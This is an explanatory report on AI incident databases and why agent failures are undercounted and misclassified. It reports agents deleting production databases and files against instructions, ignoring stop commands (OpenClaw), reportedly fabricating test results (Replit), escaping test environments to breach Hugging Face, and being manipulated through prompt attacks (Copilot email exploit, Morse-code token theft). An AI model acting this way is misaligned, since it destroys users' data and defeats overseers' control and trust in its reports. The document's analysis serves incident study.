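# AI incident databases and AI agents: what they miss, and what an empty category shows

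## Incident databases, AI agents and the question of the empty category

An AI incident database is a catalogue of events in which an AI system played a part in harm, or nearly did. Each record describes one event and links to public sources, mostly news articles. Researchers, companies and regulators consult these catalogues to learn what has gone wrong. The number of records of a given kind of failure is not a reliable guide to how often that failure happens. Treating it as one is riskiest with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions as well as producing text, because some kinds of agent failure have few records or none.

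### The aviation model and the main catalogues

The idea comes from commercial aviation. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, air travel owes much of its safety to investigating failures and archiving them in a shared database, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. That figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the archive and how much from better equipment and training. Aviation also distinguishes accidents from incidents, which AI catalogues tend to merge. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it counts as an accident if it burns them in the process.

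Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 with aviation and nuclear power in mind. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of what AI systems had already done wrong. The Partnership on AI helped him start, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the database. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) notes that human editors review each case before it is added.

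Three other general catalogues cover AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to pick out relevant events from a daily feed of world news. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository is curated by hand and includes public controversies as well as incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the reports already in the AI Incident Database by cause and severity of harm. The tracker gathers no events of its own, so it lacks any event missing from the database, and agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

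A specialist catalogue joined them in 2026. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they declare.

### What an agent is, and what one did in July 2025

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Most current agents consist of a language model and surrounding code, called scaffolding, which passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. The tools may be a web browser, an environment for running code, or a bank account. The paper defines an agent incident as an event that involves the use of an agent and directly or indirectly causes harm.

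Kumar and colleagues open with a case from July 2025, in which a coding agent on Replit, an online programming platform, reportedly deleted a production database that a live service depended on. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. A chatbot could have given equally bad advice, but a person would have had to read it and type the command. The agent issued several consequential commands without a person approving each one.

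Kumar and colleagues include a record only if it has a quotation from a source. They point out that a quotation proves that somebody made a claim but not that every detail of it is true, so "reportedly" is the right word here.

Kumar and colleagues also distinguish the Replit case from a superficially similar one. In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the message. The paper describing the flaw calls it a real-world exploit, but Kumar and colleagues class it as demonstrated, not as realized harm, because no one had documented a customer harmed by it.

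### What counts as an incident

The catalogues do not agree on the word "incident", and the disagreement bears directly on how full or empty a category looks.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's current definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Roughly, a system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without it. In a near harm, something outside the system must have prevented the damage, so a built-in safeguard working as designed usually does not qualify. For example, editors record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but normally not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Dangers that have not yet produced an event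 go into a separate class called issues.

The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards by whether harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Perset and Aranda explicitly classify near misses as hazards, so the OECD's monitor can include them, but not as incidents. Interactions between agents can be incidents or hazards.

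*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's wording, which covers "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The event must take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, but it need only have the potential to cause harm.

To show how the three definitions differ, the table applies them to invented variations on the Replit story. The AIAAIC column involves the most guesswork because AIAAIC's definition is the loosest.

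| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the database and customers lose data | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public |
| The agent begins to delete it; an engineer happens to notice and cuts off its access in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Incident if the scramble amounts to a disruption or emergency |
| The agent sends the command; the platform's own permission check blocks it | Usually no incident | Hazard | Probably no incident |
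| Researchers show on a test copy that the agent would delete it | Issue | Hazard, if real harm could plausibly follow | Probably no incident |

Developers use permission checks and sealed-off test environments so that an agent's bad actions have no effect. When these safeguards work, as with the blocked command, the AI Incident Database's rule normally keeps the attempt out of the incident count, even though the agent did the same thing as in the row where the data disappeared. The rule is sensible for a catalogue of harm, but it excludes much of the evidence of how often agents try to do things nobody asked for, even if every attempt is reported.

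Two of the definitions also depend on publicity. Under AIAAIC's wording, an event that never becomes public is not an incident, and the AI Incident Database requires someone to make an allegation. Only the OECD's definition describes the event itself, whether or not anyone hears of it. Anyone asking how many incidents go unreported has to use the word in the OECD's sense, in which an incident can exist without a report.

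The boundary is hard to apply even within one catalogue. One set of labels on the AI Incident Database marks 41 records as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown. Laws that require companies to report incidents set their own, mostly narrower, boundaries.

### Counts, rates and exposure

A count is the number of records, while a rate is the number of events divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Aviation's 81-fold improvement is an improvement in a rate, which can be calculated because the number of miles passengers flew is known.

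Ranking types of agent by number of records can give the opposite order from ranking them by records per run. Suppose that in one year a database gains 40 records about coding agents, which people ran 400 million times, and 2 about agents that make payments, which people ran 1 million times. Coding agents have twenty times as many records, but the rate for payment agents is twenty times as high, at 2 records per million runs compared with 0.1.

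Those rates still count only the incidents that reached the database. If half of all coding-agent incidents reach it but only one in fifty payment-agent incidents does, the 40 coding-agent records represent 80 incidents and the 2 payment-agent records represent 100. Coding agents then have 0.2 incidents per million runs and payment agents have 100, a rate 500 times higher, even though coding agents have more records. All these figures are invented. For real agents, nobody outside the companies that run them has a good figure for exposure, let alone for the share of incidents that reach a database.

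Percentages taken from a catalogue are easily mistaken for rates. In the Agent Incident Registry, 336 records concern generative systems in which the agent itself acted, and 81 of these, or 24%, involve realized harm. That figure is a share of records, not of agent runs or even agent malfunctions. It also depends strongly on where the records come from. When Kumar and colleagues remove records from the ten websites that supply the most, the share rises from 24% to 40%.

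Incident counts also depend on the counting unit, or what one record stands for. The Agent Incident Registry gives one record to a whole malware campaign, however many people it affects. That makes sense for a library of distinct failures, but agents run as many copies of the same software, so one fault may recur in thousands of separate runs. Sidhu and colleagues list among their open problems whether to count such repeats as one incident or many.

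The people who run these catalogues know their limits but do not always write as if they did. McGregor calls the AI Incident Database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", yet in their guide, Atherton and McGregor warn readers against presenting its counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible exposure figure and an account of what the database misses. Similarly, in *Name it to tame it*, the OECD looks forward to policymakers writing better rules by understanding "the types and frequencies of incidents", while its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* concedes that the monitor probably holds only a subset of what happens. A subset can show the types of incident well enough, but frequencies can be estimated from it only if its relation to the whole is known.

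### The reporting chain

An event has to pass every step in a series before it appears in a database category. In an invented case less dramatic than Replit's, an agent that handles a company's email sends one client's contract to another client.

1. Someone has to notice. The client who receives the contract may delete it unread.
2. Someone has to trace the event to the agent. The message went out from an employee's account, and a colleague may simply assume that the employee attached the wrong file.
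3. Someone who knows has to disclose it outside the company, which may have no duty to do so and good reasons to keep quiet.
4. A database has to collect the disclosure. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable; the source they cite is a social media post, which a catalogue fed only by news articles would not pick up unless a journalist wrote about it.
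5. Editors, or a classifier, have to admit it as an incident under the database's definition.
6. They have to classify it as an agent incident. Atherton and McGregor reserve the label "AI agent systems" for cases with evidence of consequential, multi-step execution through tools or delegated authority. A news story that says only that "an AI tool" sent the file may not supply that evidence.

An event lost at the last step is still in the database under another label, so a researcher can recover it by rereading the records, but this doesn't work for an event that nobody noticed, because the database has no record of it.

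The reporting probability is the product of an event's chances of getting through each of the six steps. If four events in five get through each step, about a quarter reach the category (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26). If half get through each step, one in 64 does. The probability depends on the kind of event, since a missing production database gets through the early steps far more easily than a misdirected contract does. It also depends on the date of counting, since months can pass between an event and its disclosure.

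### The empty category

The Agent Incident Registry has a nearly empty category of this sort. Kumar and colleagues sort agents by how much they did on their own. One category is approval-gated agents, which stop and ask a person before a consequential action. Among the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, these agents account for one attack in the wild and one failure without an attacker. Fully autonomous agents account for 33 records of these two kinds.

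The category may be empty because asking for approval first works and such failures are rare. Perhaps people ran few agents this way, so there was little exposure. Or, when a person has clicked "approve", colleagues may blame that person and never report the event as an agent's failure. Kumar and colleagues decline to choose among these explanations because they have neither exposure figures nor matched systems to compare.

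Atherton and McGregor advise that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has no incidents. Crashes of large airliners are an exception. They can hardly go unnoticed, so a year without records is a year without crashes. A nearly empty agent category could mean that the incidents are rare, as with airliner crashes, or that they happen but get lost somewhere along the chain, as with the misdirected contract.

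## How news reports become database records

The AI Incident Database and the OECD both publish their methods for collecting disclosures and accepting them as incidents, so these two steps of the reporting chain are largely public. Anyone can use those methods to work out whether a particular agent failure would have been included.

### Making a record in the AI Incident Database

A record starts with a source that a member of the public submits through a form or an editor finds by searching. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, credit 96 named submitters with about 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media reach the database, almost all of them through reports in English.

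The submitter copies the source's address, author, dates and full text into the form. The database stores this document as a report, separate from the incident record, which has a number and a title and description that editors write. Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a record on a primary document, such as a court filing, recall notice or company disclosure, followed by independent journalism. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. A user's post about an agent that wrecked a computer could therefore become a record, but somebody would have to find and submit it.

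Editors add an incident to the database if it meets five criteria. It must be a specific event and involve an identifiable AI system, though the exact model may be unknown. The system must have contributed to the harm or near harm, which must be more serious than ordinary inconvenience. At least one source must support the essential facts.

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The case easily passes most of the tests because it has a date, a named product and an identifiable person. Only the harm test is difficult, because the title describes an attempted deletion. Near harm is enough if something outside the agent prevented the loss.

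Many agent failures would not become incident records. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, so faulty code written by an agent doesn't count if a reviewer rejects it. They also exclude aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events. If a survey found that a third of companies had caught an agent opening files without authorization, it would be better evidence of how often this happens than any number of individual news stories, but it would not produce an incident record.

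Before creating a record, editors check whether the event already has one. If it does, they attach the new source to that record, whether it is a news report, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, a little over four reports per incident. Editors may count a distinct event as a variant of a known incident if it has the same system, similar causes and similar harms, or give it its own record if merging would hide something useful. The number of records therefore depends partly on how the events become public. If a company announces that one fault in its agent affected 300 customers, editors will probably create one record, but they could create three if three of those customers go separately to their local newspapers.

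Editors then date the record by when the event happened. If they can't establish that, they try the start of the harm, then the date of a lawsuit or investigation, and use the article's date only as a last resort. Some incidents have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families, and Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process and when the harm ended.

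The description is about 500 characters long, and titles include words such as "reportedly" when the facts rest on someone's claim. Editors can revise a record when new facts emerge, and may reclassify or remove it if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved.

Editors cannot make up for missing facts by wording a record carefully. Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. An outside editor usually has no access to technical details or to the number of people affected. Other facts are unavailable to everyone, for example because the company never logged what its system did or because someone destroyed the logs. Even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave such gaps. Causation is even harder to establish, because nobody can rerun the events without the AI system to see what would have happened.

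The cause of an incident can be especially hard to establish when an agent is involved. What an agent does depends on the files, web pages and messages it comes across, so without a full log, the company that ran it may be unable to reconstruct why it acted as it did. Paeth and colleagues don't see incomplete facts as a reason to give up, since investigators in aviation and cybersecurity also work with them. They recommend recording which details are known and which are only likely, as one of the classification schemes applied to the database already does.

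### Three months of records

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 records the database added from May through July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Atherton sorts each record into one of ten groups. The largest group, scams and impersonation, has 27 records. "Agentic systems, cybersecurity, and operational misuse" has 11, or 7% of the total.

Even that figure overstates how many agents went wrong on their own. Judging by their titles, six of the 11 records concern people who used an AI system for an attack or tricked one into misbehaving. In one, someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. A seventh record concerns a security company's AI-assisted threat report, which allegedly caused another firm's web domains to be blocked.

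That leaves four incidents. One is the OpenClaw case. In another, an internal agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. This is closer to a chatbot's failure than an agent's. The other two happened while developers were testing their own models. OpenAI models reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of an exploit on public websites. Both incidents had effects outside the test environment. Without those effects, the rule on testing would normally have kept them out of the database.

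The agent group's share of the total depends on what editors happened to be working on. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage and then look for earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. Fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo, more than the entire agent group, and they include 14 of the 25 records in the group for political influence operations. Without the Kosovo records, the agent share would be 8%. Several agent events from late July also missed the cutoff because editors processed them after record 1618. Atherton doesn't say how many, but if there were five, including them and leaving out the Kosovo records would have brought the share to nearly 12%. Atherton warns against reading either the clusters or the groups as measures of how often harms occurred.

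Only 56 of the 148 records describe events dated between May and July 2026. Another 88 describe earlier events, some from several years before, and four have no date. Editors added some of the older events while working through past reporting or following up previous research.

The roundup doesn't say when each record was created, but the record numbers allow an estimate. If editors assign numbers in order, they created each record no earlier than the latest event listed under a lower number. The OpenClaw case is number 1542, and number 1526 covers an event of 4 June, so the OpenClaw record dates from 4 June at the earliest, at least 101 days after the event. The table gives the same calculation for six records in the agent group. For the Meta case, the first in the batch, it uses the beginning of May.

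| Record | Date of event | Earliest possible entry | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted threat report leads to blocked domains (1587) | 31 December 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview posts exploit details (1613) | 7 April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 108 days |
| OpenClaw tries to delete emails (1542) | 23 February 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 101 days |
| Meta's internal agent gives advice that exposes data (1471) | 18 March 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 44 days |
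| Grok-linked bot transfers tokens (1556) | 4 May 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 44 days |
| OpenAI models compromise Hugging Face (1604) | 11 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 4 days |

These lags include both the time before anyone disclosed the event and the time before an editor dealt with it. Because of them, the database always has fewer records for recent months than it eventually will. For example, a researcher who searched it on 1 June for agents deleting emails in February would not have found the OpenClaw record.

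Earlier batches were smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* covers 101 record numbers for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the following three months (Atherton, 2026). The batch for February to April 2026 has 109, including a run of medical-advertising deepfakes from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, some dating back to 2023 (AI Incident Database, 2026). The jump from 109 to 148 might reflect more incidents, but at least part of it comes from where editors chose to search.

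No agent share exists yet for August to October 2026 because that period won't end for weeks. The equivalent roundup in 2025 came out on 8 November. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page includes what appears to be incident 1783. If the numbering has no gaps, editors have added at least 165 records since the July cutoff, already more than in the previous three months.

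### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor works without an editor deciding where to search. It draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD describes what follows:

1. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning, generative AI or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 of these a day.
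2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events whose summaries seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard even if its summary suggested an incident.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three articles, chosen by the ranking of their outlets.
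5. The monitor finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together.

The OECD says in one passage that it identifies around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it identifies 30. Both figures are much higher than the AI Incident Database's average of 1.6 additions a day from May to July, but that database does not count hazards as incidents.

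The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. This suits a car crash better than an agent failure, whose cause may emerge much later. For example, the first story might report only that an online service has gone down, and three weeks later the company might explain that an agent deleted its database. The monitor would probably miss the first story because it doesn't mention AI, and could record the incident only if an outlet covered the explanation. If the first story did mention an agent, the monitor could record the explanation as a second incident.

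The OECD's models can also accept weak evidence. One entry concerns a claim that a company had replaced most of its software developers with an AI model. The machine-written reasoning displayed beside it labels the information "unverified and anonymous" but still classes the event as an incident because the story describes job losses. The AI Incident Database also accepts allegations, but its editors are supposed to check that a source adequately supports the event before adding it.

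By mid-September 2026 the monitor held about 17,600 incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that these seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends*, a presentation by the monitor's builders, reports that the share is stable while the absolute number rises. It calls the share a "relative incidence rate", which is misleading because the denominator is the number of AI-related news events, not the amount of AI use. More articles about AI companies' share prices would lower this rate even if no AI system became safer.

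The same caution applies to changes between topics. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 thematic clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and some rise and fall intermittently. A theme's share can decline while its number of reports grows. If a theme goes from 50 of 500 reports to 80 of 1,600, its share halves from 10% to 5%.

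### What AIAAIC adds

AIAAIC's curators work by hand, like the AI Incident Database's editors, but they accept a wider range of events. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) cites several AIAAIC entries, including one on OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 and another on a period when ChatGPT produced gibberish. Atherton and McGregor's guide would probably exclude both, because it doesn't count collecting training data alone as an AI incident and requires a chatbot's malfunction to have some further consequence. AIAAIC is therefore more likely to record a case in which an agent behaved bizarrely in public but hurt nobody.

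The OECD's monitor is best at catching agent failures that several news outlets cover within days. The AI Incident Database can pick up a case that surfaces only in a court filing or a local paper, even years later, if someone looks for it. The OECD plans to add an open submission process, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would narrow the difference. But all three catalogues start from public sources, so even together they miss failures that never become public, such as the misdirected contract that the client deleted unread.

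### Which agent failures make the news

According to *From Incidents to Insights*, incidents that reach the media tend to be surprising or controversial, and the coverage may favour some harmed groups over others. Coverage also tends to leave out harms that nobody has yet clearly described.

A story is more likely to become a record if it has a victim readers can picture, visible damage and a new twist. Two of the 148 records from May to July cover stories with all three features, each about a missing dog in Florida. Scammers reportedly used AI-generated images of the dogs, a puppy called Hazel and another dog called Archer, to ask their owners to pay for veterinary treatment.

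Everyday agent failures are less likely to make the news. When an agent sends a contract to the wrong client, the company would rather not be named, the damage isn't visible, and the mistake is familiar because people have long emailed the wrong file. When an agent changes a setting that slows down a shop's website, customers notice the slowness but can't tell that an agent caused it. If an agent reads personnel files it had no reason to open and does nothing with them, there may be no damage to report. The Replit case was much more newsworthy because the agent deleted a production database and had ignored repeated instructions.

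Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent prominent companies and spectacular events, and to under-represent harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration. Much of agents' work is ordinary administration inside private organisations. In the agent group from May to July, eight of the 11 titles name a large technology company, a leading AI developer or one of their products, but this doesn't show that small firms' agents behave better.

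Search terms can introduce a further bias. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) analyses 12,385 articles about AI risks from six countries, 64.5% of them from the United States. Its keywords include "chatbot", "deepfake" and "driverless car" but no term for agents. The search would miss an article about an agent that mentioned only a product's name, though it would find one that contained the words "artificial intelligence".

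On the other hand, the press may give agents' failures more attention than they deserve. If a human assistant had started deleting Summer Yue's emails, no database of workplace accidents would have recorded it. The event became a story because software did it and kept going after being told to stop, and because Yue's job is to keep AI under control. The Morse code theft has a similar appeal. Strange failures witnessed by people willing to talk about them may well be more likely to be reported than comparable mistakes by humans or conventional software, so a database could make such failures look more common than they are.

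That extra interest doesn't help record failures that journalists never hear about, and it probably won't last. Journalists will cover the first agent that deletes a company's database during a code freeze, but the fiftieth case may need a famous victim or a much larger loss to get the same coverage. Databases could therefore add fewer records of a failure as it becomes more common.

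## How classification decides which categories fill up

Even when a database records an agent failure, the record can be missing from the category where a reader would look for it. A person or program has to label the record, using a taxonomy whose creators may not have had agents in mind. The size of the category also depends on whether the database counts the failure as one event or several.

### Three taxonomies for one database

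The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three schemes, none of them official, and each scheme's contributors are responsible for its labels. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, which announced the earliest scheme, explains that one record may carry several sets of labels because sensible people can classify the same incident differently.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies incidents by harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that occurred from harm that may still occur. Sidhu and colleagues explain that tangible harm must involve an observable injury, loss or damage. Replit's deleted data would count as tangible harm that occurred, regardless of why the agent deleted it. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify every incident independently.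 This takes a lot of labour, and CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports just over 200 classified incidents.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals with technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what probably went wrong inside it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the taxonomy separates what is known from what is only likely. For the Replit incident, an annotator could enter the goal (writing software) and the method (a language model) as known, but could only suggest a technical cause.

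The MIT labels come from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks extracted from other documents. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy divides risks into seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and then into subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether categories designed for possible risks suit records of actual events. A risk can be easy to define but require evidence that news reports rarely contain, such as evidence of what an AI system was trying to achieve.

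Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the three taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database. The Replit case (*Incident 1152*) has only MIT labels, so a researcher who filters by CSET's harm categories won't find it, even though data loss is the kind of harm those categories cover.

### How a language model assigns the labels

Human annotators could not keep up with the database, so a language model assigns the MIT labels. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original version, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in two steps:

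1. The model summarises all the reports on an incident, lists the harms they describe, and chooses a domain, a subdomain and the causal labels.
2. In a separate request, it rates the severity of each harm. It sees only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to mistakes.

The model also writes a short justification for every choice, which lets a person trace a mistake. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. That figure doesn't measure how often the model picks the wrong subdomain.

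The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test that covered subdomains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. The team compared eight language models' labels with the consensus. On domains and causes, several models matched the consensus at least as often as the reviewers had matched each other. On subdomains, the models that fell short of the reviewers' level of agreement did so by about one incident, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample of 10.

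This comparison somewhat overstates how well the models do against the reviewers. Suppose the two reviewers agree on seven of 10 incidents, and on each of the other three the consensus adopts one reviewer's original answer. The reviewers then match the consensus 8.5 times on average. A model that matches it seven times reaches the "human baseline" but does worse than the average reviewer.

The sample is also too small to test rare categories. The team chose one incident from each of the seven domains and one more from each of the three most common, so only two came from the system safety domain. Two incidents are too few to show whether a model can reliably distinguish an AI system pursuing its own goals from one that is merely unreliable. A model could get that distinction badly wrong and still score well overall. Suppose 30 of 988 records belong under "own goals" and the model puts 24 of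 them under unreliability. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 2.4 percentage points, but the category would lose 80% of its records.

The human reviewers also had trouble judging severity. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worst at assigning the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight scored below chance. After the team rewrote the instructions for that task, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five sets of labels. But the team tested the model on the same 10 incidents it had used to improve the instructions. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

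The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users of its charts that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But its introduction to the tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. Until someone does, the strongest claims about the classifier have very little evidence behind them.

### Eight records

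In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covered 988 records, of which 261 were in the domain "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Of those, 253 were in the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". The domain's four other subdomains had eight records combined: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, AI possessing dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and AI welfare.

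The category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is also relevant to agents, and it is almost as empty. It had only six of the 283 records in the domain for malicious actors. Of the rest, 193 concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 concerned disinformation, surveillance and influence.

Missing labels account for some of this. Record numbers had passed 1,600 by then, so roughly 600 records had no MIT labels on that page, allowing for some unused numbers. The gap probably affects agents more than most systems because so many agent cases are recent. The Replit case from July 2025 has labels, but the attack on Hugging Face a year later, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, has none. Someone who searched the page in July for AI systems acting against their developers' wishes would have found at most eight candidates, not including this attack.

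The backlog can't be the whole explanation, though. MIT's own tracker already had more labelled incidents than the database's page shows. *Risk Classification Overview* listed 426 under malicious actors, including 329 cases of fraud and scams. According to the tracker's *Timeline* page, which covers 2015 to 2025, "lack of capability or robustness" accounts for the overwhelming majority of system-safety incidents. The tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents, so it includes much of what the database's page lacks.

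Labels can also change after the fact. The AI Incident Database had 270 records under system safety in March 2025 and 261 in July 2026, while the other four domains listed on the page all grew. New incidents can't make a category smaller, so somebody must have changed or removed labels on old records. A researcher who compared only the two totals might mistake this relabelling for an end to system-safety failures.

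According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and scams rose every year. As with the themes in the OECD's monitor, a falling share doesn't show that there were fewer failures of capability or robustness.

The version of the taxonomy on the database's page has 23 subdomains, and none covers failures that arise between agents. If one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent drove a price to an absurd level, the classifier would have to put the incident under something else, most likely lack of capability. A reader looking for multi-agent failures would find no count for them, rather than a count of zero.

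### Two labels for the Replit case

The classifier put the Replit case under "lack of capability or robustness" and listed the cause as an AI system and the outcome as unintentional. The label clearly fits MIT's definition, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions, because the agent deleted a production database during a code freeze.

But "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is defensible too. Despite the category's title, its definition begins with systems that act in conflict with human goals, "especially the goals of designers or users", and the agent reportedly acted against repeated instructions from its user. The definition also mentions that such a system may use deception, and the agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data.

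Choosing between the two labels requires knowing why the agent acted as it did. The first is better if the agent lost track of the instructions and misunderstood how the platform's backups worked, and the second is better if it put finishing its task ahead of the instructions and then covered up the damage. News reports can't establish which happened, and the agent's own explanation is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible but false account of its actions.

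Given so little evidence, "lack of capability" is the more cautious choice for this record, but applying the same caution to every record keeps the other category empty. Almost any agent that acts against its user's wishes has also failed to perform reliably, so the broader label nearly always fits, while the narrower one requires evidence about the agent's aims. Because the classifier has to choose one subdomain per incident, it chooses the broader one. The MIT team suggests scoring every category for relevance instead. The Replit incident could then score highly on both, and a reader interested in either would find it.

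Some types of agent failure are common in the database but have no category in the taxonomy. Agents deleting their users' data is one. A human editor linked the Replit record to a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, which lists records by the kind of system involved, has at least five more:

- A Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, including its database and snapshots.
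- Google's Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's entire D: drive while clearing a cache.
- Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop.
- A Cursor agent reportedly deleted the production database of PocketOS.
- An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted most of the files in a start-up founder's home directory.

Including Replit and Gemini CLI, there are seven such records. The totals for MIT's subdomains don't show this pattern. The database also suggests similar incidents automatically by comparing text. For Replit, its suggestions include a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake.

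### One attack or 700

A database's totals depend heavily on what it counts as one incident. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. The AI Incident Database has one record of the attack, with 12 reports attached.

The OECD's monitor has at least nine entries on the Hugging Face breach, dated from 20 July to 10 August. The earliest, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, doesn't name OpenAI, which acknowledged its models' role only on 21 July. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* was added that day. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles explains some of the later duplicates, but not why *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and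 Modal Labs Customer* both appear under 28 July. Conflicting details may have made matching harder. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* dates the attack to 11–13 July, while *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* gives 22 July.

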